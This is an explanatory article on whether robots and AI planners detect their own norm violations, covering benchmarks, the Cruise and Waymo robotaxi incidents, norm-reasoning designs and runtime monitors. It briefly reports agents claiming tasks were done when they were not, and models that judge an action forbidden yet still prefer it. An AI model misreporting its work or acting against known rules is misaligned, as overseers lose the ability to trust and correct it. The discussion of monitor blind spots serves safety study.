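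Pointing out the norm is not always enough either. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to write the planner a hint from the picture, which raised Gemini's compliance to 50.2 per cent. In the bedroom scenes, the hints identified the right norm 94 per cent of the time, but Gemini both kept the norm and reached the goal in only 16 per cent of those scenes.

### What models understand in real footage

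NormAct's scenes are computer graphics. Rezaei, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *EgoNormia*, used real video that people had recorded with cameras they wore. There are 1,853 questions about 1,077 clips. In one clip, a hiking companion is stuck in the mud, so the norm of helping conflicts with the norm of keeping yourself safe. The model has to choose the best next action from five options, and then the best reason for it. (The answer is to get onto dry ground first.)

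The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both right in 53.7 per cent of cases, while people did so in 92.4 per cent. Always picking the same option would have scored about 25 per cent. The researchers' choice of questions probably widened the gap between the model and people. Two people had to check each question, which favours human agreement, and a filter removed questions that a model could answer without seeing the video.

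When Rezaei and colleagues examined the models' reasoning on 100 questions, they attributed more than 70 per cent of the errors to reasoning about norms and less than 25 per cent to perception. As in NormAct, the models mostly perceived the scenes correctly and still chose badly. Retrieving the five most similar examples from the same collection raised GPT-4o's score from 39.8 to 49.2 per cent, while random examples raised it only to 41.3. Retrieval worked better here than in NormAct, perhaps because an example from a similar scene shows how a norm applies, which a general rule doesn't.

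In a pilot study with 543 of these questions, *EgoGapBench* (2026) found another source of error. Models chose an added option much more often when it described something happening in the video than when it described a random action, and only the first kind lowered their accuracy. The models seem to confuse what somebody in the video is doing with what the person wearing the camera should do, so a robot with this weakness might follow a jaywalker across the road.

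Models do much better when someone asks them directly about a norm. Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, gave five models 30 short stories and 30 comic strips about knocking on doors, littering, queueing, being punctual and offering a seat to an elderly person. They asked eight questions about each, such as what the norm was and whether anyone had broken it. The models correctly answered 95.3 per cent of the questions about the stories and 83.6 per cent of those about the comics. GPT-4o did best, with 98.8 and 92.5 per cent. Two of the researchers wrote the answer key, and outside evaluators checked the answers for two of the five norms and agreed with nearly all of them.

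Both this study and NormAct include queueing. The models Chowdhury and colleagues tested are older than NormAct's planners, but they could usually tell when a character in a story had jumped a queue. When nobody mentioned queues, NormAct's planners waited in line in only 9.3 per cent of trials. Some of that difference may come from the pictures, since the older models also did worse on comics than on text. But the question "Is there norm violation?" also prompts a model to look for one, and a robot asked to pick up a parcel gets no such cue.

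Crowds create a more basic difficulty. *SocialNav-SUB* (Munje, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses 60 short scenes from the camera of a robot steered by remote control around a university campus, with an average of nearly seven people per scene. The researchers wrote 4,968 multiple-choice questions about where those people were, how they were moving and whether they were interacting with the robot, and collected answers from at least five participants per scene.

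Because people often disagreed, the score is the average share of human answers that match the model's. If three out of five people say that a pedestrian is making way for the robot, a model that gives the same answer scores 0.6 on that question. Always giving the most popular answer would score 0.74 overall, and the average participant scored 0.60. The best model, o4-mini, scored 0.62. A simple program that applied hand-written rules to the pedestrians' tracked positions scored 0.64.

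So the model was about as good as an ordinary participant but no better than a few rules applied to good measurements. It fell furthest below the most popular answers on questions about where people were, at 0.54 against 0.71, and came closer on social interaction, at 0.66 against 0.76. This contrasts with EgoNormia, where perception caused a minority of the errors. Telling two pedestrians apart in a crowd may be harder than seeing that someone is stuck in the mud. Munje and colleagues also found that giving models extra information about the scene brought their routes closer to those of the human operators, similar to the effect of the descriptions in NormAct.

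*From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Experts drew three or four possible paths on images from a robot's camera, and 54 people chose the one they would take. In most of the sampled scenes, the model's two top-ranked paths matched the most popular human choices. The test is fairly easy, because two random picks from three or four paths would include any given path at least half the time. It also gives the model a few sensible routes to choose from, whereas a robot's planner has to come up with its own.

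None of these scores come from a robot acting on its own among people. The closest comes from an extra test by Rezaei and colleagues, with 11 questions about video from a robotic assistant. Even with retrieved examples, GPT-4o got 5 right, compared with 8 for people. Eleven questions are too few to show much, and the model wasn't controlling the robot.

### Are newer models better?

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave newer versions of all three NormAct planners a different test. The researchers invented 50 arbitrary norms, such as a rule about which door to leave by, so that no model could remember them from its training. The model controls a newcomer on a grid that represents a café, a shop or a similar place. For 200 steps, it can watch the other characters, and a red cross appears on anyone who breaks the norm, including the newcomer. It then has to complete new tasks without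 breaking the norm at all.

Claude Opus 5 managed this in 55.3 per cent of trials in a familiar layout, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0 per cent. Opus 5 still completed 95.7 per cent of its goals. When told the norm, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.7 per cent. People scored 88.0 per cent, but this counts only the best performance on each of 25 norms, so an average participant would have done worse.

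We can't tell from this whether newer models would do better in NormAct. The invented norms are harder to guess than "wash the bowl", but the red crosses are much clearer feedback than a robot gets in a kitchen. Still, newer models also follow a norm far better when someone states it than when they have to work it out. They made little use of other characters' good behaviour. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed it had to keep its distance from members of other groups. Other characters made 173 moves that contradicted this belief without being penalised, but the model revised it only after getting a red cross itself.

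Norms also vary between communities more than these benchmarks reflect. EgoNormia's annotators were all from the United States, and Zhao and colleagues say their choice of norms is not culturally universal. One of NormAct's rules requires the robot to go up to a family member before answering, which some households would find considerate and others unnecessary. A low score can therefore mean that a planner missed a norm or that its behaviour would have been acceptable in another community.

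### Would the planner notice afterwards?

NormAct tests whether a planner considers a norm while planning and acting, but not whether it notices a violation afterwards. After each round, the planner gets a new picture, which might show the tap still running, and must decide whether the task is finished. Nobody asks whether it has done anything wrong, so planners might have been able to identify some of the 779 violations if asked.

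Research on robots that review their own behaviour is only loosely related to this question. In *The Robot's Inner Critic* (2026), a robot observes its own movements, and a vision-language model checks them for awkwardness, rather than broken norms, so that the robot can try again. *WSM-Aware HRI* (Zhang et al., 2026) is more relevant. It describes a robot that could enter a room with a "Do Not Disturb" sign and count the trip as successful navigation. The paper's system treats the sign as part of the state of the world and reports it to the user. These scenarios are illustrative and don't show how often a robot would miss the sign.

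*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a two-week trial by Shapira and colleagues, in which twenty AI researchers worked with software agents that could send email and run commands on a computer. In several cases, agents reported completing a task when the state of the system showed that they hadn't. If an agent can be wrong about whether it completed a task, its account of which norms it kept also needs checking.

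Recognising a violation may not change what the agent does, either. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) found cases in three types of language model where the model correctly judged that a policy disallowed an action but still preferred to take it. When the researchers altered the models' internal activity to shift that judgement, the preference changed much less than the judgement did. Such a model would have the right information but be unable to act on it, so it would meet only half of the definition of awareness used here.

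Researchers could test this directly with fairly little effort. They could show each planner its own violations from the 779, mixed with trials in which it kept the norm, and count how many violations it identified and how many false alarms it raised. Asking "Did you break a norm?" would be a broad hint, so it would be better to start with a neutral question, such as "Is there anything the owner should know?"

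Faults could last much longer if a planner always misses the same kinds of violation than if it sometimes misses violations of any kind. At a detection probability of 1 per cent, as calculated earlier, a fault leads to 100 violations on average. If the robot also had an independent 50 per cent chance of recognising and reporting each violation, the combined detection probability would be 1 − 0.99 × 0.5, or 50.5 per cent, and the average would fall to about two violations. But if the robot always recognised half of its faults and never recognised the other half, the average would fall only to about 50. A test would therefore need to distinguish between these two patterns.

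## What has happened when deployed robots broke rules unawares?

Somebody has to notice a breach on a street before anyone can count it, unlike in a test scene. The fullest records concern robotaxis, driverless cars that carry passengers, because American regulators investigate them and publish some of the files. These records suggest that a robotaxi can break a rule without knowing it either because it misreads the scene or because it follows a different rule.

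### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) pieced together a timeline from two reports Cruise had commissioned, one by a law firm and one by the engineering firm Exponent. He advises readers to assume that both present the company as favorably as possible.

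The woman was crossing against the pedestrian signal. She had passed through the robotaxi's lane when oncoming traffic made her stop in the next one. A human-driven Nissan hit her there and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The Nissan's driver fled. The table gives times in seconds from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

| Time | On the street | In the robotaxi's software |
|---|---|---|
| −7.7 | She is crossing the robotaxi's lane | It predicts that she will be gone in time, and keeps accelerating |
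| −4.8 | She is in the next lane, ahead of the Nissan | The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan meet, but it does not consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | A camera captures the impact |
| −2.0 | She has not yet come clear of the Nissan | It loses track of her, then recognises her only now and again |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 6.5 metres ahead | Braking now would avoid her, but it does not brake |
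| −0.25 | She is directly in front | It brakes and steers, because something occupies the space ahead |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) | It classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.8 | The robotaxi stops on top of her and moves off 0.05 seconds later | It begins to pull over |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body resists the car | It registers a loss of traction |
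| 5.8 to 8.8 | The robotaxi slows and stops with a wheel on her leg | The wheel slip triggers a restricted driving mode |

The robotaxi moved off because its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car's own bodywork largely hid the woman from its lidar (sensors that measure distance with laser light). After a side impact, the car was designed to pull out of traffic and reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that reduces the risk of another crash. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car also failed to identify that it was already in the lane beside the kerb.

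If the software had classified the impact as frontal, the robotaxi would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. Cruise later recalled its cars over a defect in this software. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, the software could try to pull over after some collisions "instead of remaining stationary". A correct classification would have spared the woman about six metres of dragging, though it would not have prevented either impact.

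The car misread the facts, although it had much of the information it needed. It had tracked the woman for more than half a minute before it lost her. Her feet and lower legs stayed in view of a wide-angle camera on its left side, and the software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) says the robotaxi had in essence forgotten her. A person who saw someone get knocked down in the next lane and then felt a bump would connect the two, and Exponent accepted that an alert driver would have got out to look.

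The robotaxi stopped the second time because a wheel slipped. It never detected that it was dragging someone, and without the slip it might have gone on for up to 30 metres. A crude check for abnormal motion limited the harm after much more sophisticated detectors had failed.

The robotaxi had probably committed an earlier violation too. In the 2.6 seconds that the woman spent in its lane, it sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph. California law requires a driver approaching someone on a crossing to take care and slow down as necessary, and Koopman thinks the robotaxi may have broken this rule. If the Nissan had stopped in time, the robotaxi would have driven past behind her, and probably no one would have checked its speed.

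People did notice the dragging, but too late to stop it. Contractors in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what was happening, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have needed their permission to move at all. A bystander called the emergency services two minutes after the crash, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise ever did. Cruise's crisis team took more than six hours to work out that the car had dragged the woman. By the time Cruise briefed regulators, over a hundred people at the company knew, but nobody volunteered the fact. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which says it learned of the dragging from another agency, suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October.

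### Why Waymo's cars passed school buses

American school buses have flashing red lights and a *stop arm*, a stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus. Other drivers must stop and wait while children get on or off. Robotaxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, often stopped but then drove on too early.

The case that drew attention to the problem happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025, when a Waymo car with no safety driver came out of a side street towards the right-hand side of a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) says that the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reported Waymo's reply that the bus had blocked the driveway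 its car was leaving and that the lights and stop sign were not visible. That may be true of the moment when the car set off, since the stop arm was on the far side of the bus, but it is less convincing for the end of the manoeuvre, when the car drove right past the arm.

In December, Waymo gave the regulator a more general explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do next. After that, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car would drive on to clear the road.

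On this account, the software contained the right norm but did not apply it. Telling the car that children were getting off would probably not have helped, because it had already stopped for the bus. A second norm, about not obstructing others, then took priority, so the software could register the violation as a success because the car was no longer in the way.

The Cruise car was also trying to get out of the way. Koopman can imagine that complaints about stranded robotaxis blocking streets in San Francisco influenced that design. If so, engineers responded to a conspicuous fault in a way that made a less conspicuous one more likely. People are less likely to notice a car passing a bus, which takes only seconds, than one blocking a street.

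### Who noticed, and how soon

Waymo's own field monitoring detected what the company calls the first known event of this kind, also on 22 September. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. This may have been the Atlanta event, but Waymo did not name a city in its report to NHTSA, and NHTSA says the Atlanta car stopped. Waymo also did not say whether the car flagged the event or a person found it in the data, so the car's own logs may have helped identify it.

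In Austin, Texas, the school district's buses have cameras that film anyone who passes the stop arm. In FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, an officer in the district's police department said that its bus drivers had reported nothing about Waymo. News from Atlanta prompted the district to review its footage, which showed Waymo cars repeatedly passing its buses. NHTSA also learned of the problem from the news. The form opening its investigation on 17 October lists "Media Reports" as what prompted it.

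NHTSA had one case at that point, but Waymo's cars had driven over 100 million miles and were adding about two million a week, so it concluded that earlier incidents of the same kind were very likely. By 20 November, Austin had counted 19 such incidents. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers to Waymo, put the average at 1.5 violations a week.

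Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October. On 30 October, a company committee decided to release a fix ahead of the normal schedule, and the new software reached the last affected car on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. That is quick for a vehicle recall, which usually requires a garage visit, but at Austin's average rate, another twelve violations would occur in that city alone in eight weeks.

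Even the camera system had a delay. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, all 19 violations had taken place by 14 November, but the district's letter mentions three that it had learned of since 18 November, at least four days after they happened. That is soon enough to fine someone or fix software, but too late to protect a child in the road.

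The dates also raise a doubt about Waymo's explanation. According to FOX 7 Austin, the period in which the cameras caught the 19 violations began on 19 August, a day before the date of the software release that Waymo blames and about a month before most of the fleet had it. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools have recorded nine violations since May. If those dates are right, some cars passed buses before the faulty release existed. Waymo links only 12 citations to the fault it described, all for events between 25 September and 14 November. An older fault may have been there for months without anyone connecting the cases.

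### Did the violations stop?

Waymo wrote to the Austin district on 5 November that software updates were in place. The district replied that five of the 19 violations had happened since then. In one, a car drove past a stopped bus moments after a pupil had crossed in front of it, while the pupil was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets for about four hours each morning and afternoon, and Waymo refused.

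Some cars did not have the correction until 17 November, so those five cases do not prove that it failed. Later cases are better evidence. On 1 December, a car passed an Austin bus that had been standing with its lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported about two dozen violations in Austin by late January, at least four of them since the correction. After Waymo and the district ran a joint test with two robotaxis and seven buses of different makes, "they had another two or three violations," according to a school official quoted in a document on the Oregon Legislature's website.

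One of the later cases had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the case. The car passed the bus because the worker's answer was wrong, so changing the priority between two rules could not have prevented the violation. The same visible violation can therefore continue after a successful repair, because another fault also causes it.

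In November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA says most of the incidents it has identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has not published the total. Bot Mutiny's blog post on the filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), says the agency marked it as confidential. Since most incidents came after the fix, a total that includes Austin's first 19 cases would also have to include at least 20 later ones. The filing lists only eight citations from Austin, so NHTSA may be counting differently.

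Even if most of the violations came after the update, they may have become less frequent. Waymo finished the update about three months into the school year, and almost a year passed between then and the query. A small majority spread over that longer period would mean fewer violations per week than before. The update most likely reduced the violations without ending them, which is roughly what Waymo claimed in January when it spoke of "material improvement".

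Waymo now says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is the company's own claim, and few school buses run during the summer holidays. It is still better evidence than a lack of complaints would be, at least in Austin, where school buses carry cameras to detect this violation.

The problems are no longer limited to school buses. On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for cars that enter closed freeway lanes and one for cars that respond wrongly to people directing traffic by hand. California had just barred Waymo's cars from freeways because they had driven into active construction zones, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. For an earlier 2026 recall over such zones, NHTSA describes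 a planned update that would help the cars avoid them and detect when they are already inside one. That detection would supply a little of the awareness missing in the bus cases, and could prompt a car to slow down or call for help.

Software agents raise a similar question about what they detect. In 2026, some acted on real computer systems during misconfigured tests, but the misconfiguration alone does not show that they mistook those systems for test systems.

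### A collision the car did detect

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. She had got out of a car in a queue and hurried across the road between it and the car in front, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). NHTSA says she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

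Waymo says that its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before hitting her. It also says that, according to its own peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so the car would have had more than five times as much energy at 14 mph as at 6.

The aftermath differed from the Cruise case at almost every step. The car stopped almost at once and stayed there. It had registered what it hit, and the people who received that information acted on it. A remote worker called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police. Waymo told NHTSA about the collision the same day.

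As in Tallinn, the car could have registered the collision and still missed a violation. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) lists the regulator's questions, including whether the car was cautious enough for a street full of children and whether it kept to the speed limit. Waymo's model can't settle whether the car was cautious enough, because it only estimates how well an attentive driver would have braked in the same situation. Such a driver might have seen the crossing guard and the double-parked cars and approached more slowly. If the car did drive too fast for the conditions, nothing in Waymo's account suggests that the car registered this. It might have passed the school at the same speed on many other mornings when no child stepped out and no one investigated.

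### How a low crash rate can hide violations

HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a page on a news aggregator, quotes Waymo as claiming that its cars have 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human-driven cars. The figure is Waymo's own, and judging it would require knowing the mileage behind it and which human drivers were used for comparison. If it is correct, Waymo's cars have one serious-injury crash for every twenty that people have over the same distance, which would be an excellent reason to let them drive.

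The school-bus cases are consistent with such a figure, because Waymo reported no collisions in any of them. Austin's average of 1.5 violations a week comes to about 54 in a 36-week school year. If one in a thousand led to a collision, they would cause about one collision every eighteen years. That would be too rare to detect in the crash statistics of a fleet that drives two million miles a week.

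The risk to children depends heavily on *k*, but its value is a guess, and the record provides little evidence about it. If two dozen cars pass a bus and none of them hits anyone, *k* could still be as high as about 12 per cent, by the same reasoning that set a limit on violations at the Tallinn crossing. Waymo plausibly argues that *k* is low because the sensors that detect people keep working while a car drives past a bus.

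But a low *k* also makes violations harder to notice. American companies must report robotaxi crashes to NHTSA, and a crash report prompted the Santa Monica investigation. An illegal passing without a crash triggers no such report, so NHTSA learned of the Atlanta case from the news. If crashes were the only way to discover these violations, the detection probability *d* would equal *k*. With *k* at one in a thousand, a fault would cause an average of 1,000 violations before it was discovered. A car that is better at avoiding people can therefore break the rules that protect them for longer. In Austin, cameras on the buses raised *d* far above *k*, but most traffic rules are not monitored by dedicated cameras.

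Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and in far greater numbers. In Austin they did so 10,000 to 12,000 times a year until the district began using cameras to fine them. The figure has since fallen to a little over 7,000, with fewer repeat offenders, according to School Transportation News' *waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. In the 12 January case, six vehicles passed the bus, and Waymo's, the only one without a driver, was the first to stop.

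These totals cannot be used to compare robotaxis with human drivers, because Austin has vastly more human drivers. Waymo says it is confident that its cars do better than people around school buses, and it may be right. Testing the claim would require the number of violations per school bus encountered for both groups. Waymo has said only that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week nationwide, and dividing Austin's violations by that figure would greatly understate the city's rate.

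A fine also affects human drivers and robotaxis differently. A human driver who is fined may stop next time, but other drivers learn very little from it. The robotaxis share their software, so the 19 tickets in effect went to one driver who kept reoffending, and a successful correction would have fixed every car overnight. That correction would not have revealed to Waymo any other rules its cars were breaking.

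In *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, a December 2025 letter to Waymo, NHTSA asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus and how the company had first learned of each incident. The first answer would provide the number of encounters, which is still needed to calculate a violation rate. The second would show how many violations Waymo had found itself and how many it knew about only from other people's video.

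## Can a robot check its own conduct against norms?

The cameras on Austin's school buses recorded violations that the robotaxis' own software had not flagged. Few norms are monitored by dedicated cameras, so many researchers would rather build the check into the robot.

### What norm competence requires

In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) count a rule as a norm only if enough people both follow it and expect others to follow it. Queueing for coffee is a norm, but taking milk in coffee is only a common preference, because nobody insists that others do it.

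A robot first needs a way to represent norms. One proposed notation links each norm's action to a context and assigns it a number from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (prescribed). Something that people frown upon would get a slightly higher number than something they forbid. A margin around the number reflects how consistently people follow the norm. When two norms conflict, the robot can use these numbers to choose the weaker one to breach.

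The robot must also activate the norms that fit its situation. When the researchers asked people which norms applied in everyday scenes, such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95 per cent of the norms they named belonged to only one scene. A robot could classify the whole scene ("this is a library") and load the norms for it. Or it could let single features trigger norms, so that seeing someone else's phone would activate the norm against taking it. *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* (Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil, 2015) had already proposed that people's norms depend on context and that people update them continuously.

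Comparing every possible plan with every norm would take far too long. Malle, Bello and Scheutz therefore suggest keeping the robot in one kind of place, such as a nursing home, and checking each new goal against its duties there. If the goal matches none of them, the robot asks about it. This would catch an odd request, but it would not have stopped the robot in Tallinn, because its errand matched its duties.

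A robot also has to learn and revise norms, but it learns little about prohibitions by watching people, because obeying a prohibition usually involves no visible action. If nobody in a shared flat ever enters the lodger's room, the robot sees only a closed door. The researchers would build in a starting set of norms and let the robot add to it through instruction and observation.

They say less about communication, but they point out that a robot trained only to imitate good behaviour cannot express the norms behind it. It can report that an action scored best, but not that the alternative would have been rude. Their requirements also don't include reviewing the robot's past actions, although five years earlier Scheutz and Malle had counted monitoring one's own conduct as part of moral competence. A robot could meet all these requirements while planning a route and never find out that it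 had misjudged the rug.

### A vacuum robot that weighs its norms

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, built a simulated vacuum robot that reasons with explicit norms. It cleans two rooms while a person wanders between them, with a 12.5 per cent chance of changing rooms at each time step. Its norms are weighted formulas in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about what must hold always or until something else happens.

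| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Don't talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Don't get damaged | 200 |
| Don't injure people or allow them to be injured | 40,000 |

The robot often cannot obey every norm at once, so at each step its planner either keeps or suspends each norm. Suspending a norm adds a penalty equal to its weight. Later penalties count for slightly less, by a factor of 0.99 per step. The planner looks for the behaviour with the lowest expected total penalty.

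In one scenario, a puddle would damage the robot but will dry up in three steps. The penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99<sup>2</sup>, about 2.97, and the penalty for vacuuming is 200. The robot waits, and cleans the other room if the person makes a mess there in the meantime.

In another scenario there is broken glass, which won't disappear and injures the person whenever they walk in. Leaving it for a single step costs at least

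1 × 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001.

Vacuuming it costs 200, because the glass damages the robot. The robot vacuums it up.

A further version lets the robot warn the person, who is on the phone. There is an 80 per cent chance that the call will still be going on when the robot arrives, so interrupting has an expected penalty of 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. Leaving the glass on the floor forever adds 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 103.96 is still less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass. With a discount factor of 0.999 instead of 0.99, leaving the glass would add 1,000, and the robot would vacuum it up. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting future wrongs is debatable.

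After every step, the software also recomputes from the robot's history which norms the robot suspended and when. The robot is therefore aware, in the functional sense used here, of any violation its model can represent. None of the planners discussed so far keeps such a record.

But the robot's model has to include the broken glass. Suppose its camera mistakes the shards for a reflection. The robot then treats the room as clean and safe, so leaving it alone breaks no norm in the model. If the person walks in and cuts a foot, the robot will record no suspended norm unless it detects the injury. Weighting the norms doesn't help with a hazard that the model leaves out, just as the impact penalty didn't protect the muddy rug.

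A robot that could represent doubt would do better. If it gave the glass a probability of only 1 per cent, leaving the floor alone would have an expected penalty of about 50. Vacuuming would have one of about 2, because it damages the robot only if the glass is there. The large weight on injury would therefore make the robot cautious even about glass it thought unlikely to be there. However, the method assumes that the robot knows what state the room is in and how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. Kasenberg and Scheutz leave other cases to future work. Even a robot that handled doubt would ignore glass to which it gave no probability at all, because the weight on injury, however large, would be multiplied by zero.

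The method also slows as norms are added. Four norms can be kept or suspended in 16 combinations at each step, but with thirty norms there are more than a billion. The researchers suggest considering only the norms likely to be relevant, which requires the robot to recognise its context correctly.

### Learning to recognise a violation

Since nobody can write down every norm, other researchers have trained software to recognise violations from examples. An early attempt used *Goofus and Gallant*, a children's comic strip in which Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant well. A classifier trained on the strip told good conduct from bad with up to 90 per cent accuracy, and scored 83 and 85 per cent on two other collections of text.

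In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021), Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues used this classifier to guide software agents through three text games. In one, a superhero has to stop a bank robbery, and the quickest way is to beat an informant and shoot the robber. An agent rewarded only for succeeding learned to prefer the violent route. Three other agents also used the classifier's output, and two of them took the peaceful route almost every time.

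The classifier's verdicts depended heavily on wording. The researchers had crowdworkers describe each action in three ways, and with one set of descriptions an agent mixed violent and peaceful actions. On average, the classifier rated "annoy teammates" as more acceptable than unacceptable (0.345 against 0.218), but "go south" as less acceptable than unacceptable (0.279 against 0.365).

Chowdhury and colleagues found that newer language models judge short stories about norms much better than older ones. But in those tests someone else has already described what happened, whereas a robot has to produce the description itself. If it hasn't detected the mud on its wheels, it will submit something like "carried the box across the room", and any good classifier will label that acceptable.

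Even an accurate classifier can raise mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose it is right 90 per cent of the time about both good and bad actions, and one action in a hundred breaks a norm. Out of 1,000 actions, it will flag 9 of the 10 violations and 99 of the 990 acceptable actions. An owner who gets eleven false alarms for every real one may well turn the system off.

*Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI*, published by Tufts Now, describes a different kind of check, which Scheutz has patented. The system clones the robot's operating system and tests the clone's behaviour in a simulation. If the clone meets the standards for norms, the robot may carry on. If not, the system can override the robot's intended action or shut the robot down.

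How much this test would catch depends on where the simulated scenes come from. If engineers design them, the simulator records a traffic light as red even if the clone misreads it as green, so the test can reveal a misreading that the robot could never report. But the engineers have to think of including whatever causes the misreading, such as a lit billboard behind the light. If the system instead builds the scene from the robot's interpretation of its camera images, it will copy the robot's mistake, and the simulated light will be green too.

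### Monitors that watch the robot at work

A *runtime monitor* is a program that follows what a robot observes and does, and raises an alarm when something seems to be going wrong. In much of the research, "wrong" means that the robot is about to fail its task. The monitor in *Progress Probes P^2* (2026) is of this kind. It turns everything the robot has observed and done up to time *t*, written τ<sub>*t*</sub>, into a score *s*(τ<sub>*t*</sub>) that measures how far the run departs from successful ones. The alarm goes off at

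*T*<sub>δ</sub> = inf { *t* : *s*(τ<sub>*t*</sub>) > δ },

which is the first time the score exceeds a threshold δ. If the robot then completes its task anyway, the alarm counts as a false positive.

By that definition, an alarm about muddy wheels would be a false positive whenever the box arrived safely. Designers who tuned the monitor to reduce false positives would be training it to ignore mud on the rug.

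Such monitors can be good at detecting failed tasks. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) combines a detector for erratic movement with a vision-language model that detects a lack of progress. In a test where a robot had to close a box, the combination caught every failure, with a false-alarm rate of 13 per cent. The vision-language model did much worse when it was given a single image instead of a video, because it classified a box that wasn't closed yet as a failure. A norm monitor could easily make the same mistake, for example by classifying a mop leaning against the sofa as a mess left behind when the robot is still cleaning.

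In *HomeSafe-Bench*, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on something closer to norms, using 438 clips of household robots doing something physically dangerous. The clips were made with a simulator or a video generator. A warning gets full marks if it comes after the danger becomes visible and at least 0.2 seconds before it is too late to prevent the harm. The table gives some monitors' results as percentages of clips. The remaining warnings came late.

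| Monitor | Missed | Too early | Well timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7 | 53.9 | 22.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 9.6 | 66.9 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.2 | 37.9 | 13.9 |
| HD-Guard | 32.2 | 24.9 | 15.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 55.5 | 10.7 | 7.3 |

The models that missed few hazards mostly gave their warnings before any hazard was visible. Every clip contains a hazard, so a monitor that raised an alarm at the start of each would miss nothing. The test therefore doesn't show how often these monitors would interrupt a robot that was doing nothing wrong. It also covers physical hazards rather than social norms, and GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 have each had several successors.

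In HD-Guard, the system Pu and colleagues built, a small model sorts video frames into green, yellow and red, and passes the yellow ones to a larger, slower model. The system takes about 3.1 seconds to respond, but Pu and colleagues say that hazards often develop within one second. Its tendency to warn early makes up for some of the delay. The larger model also receives only the last two frames, and in one case it missed a hazard because the important clues had appeared earlier. The Cruise robotaxi had a similar problem when it lost track of the woman.

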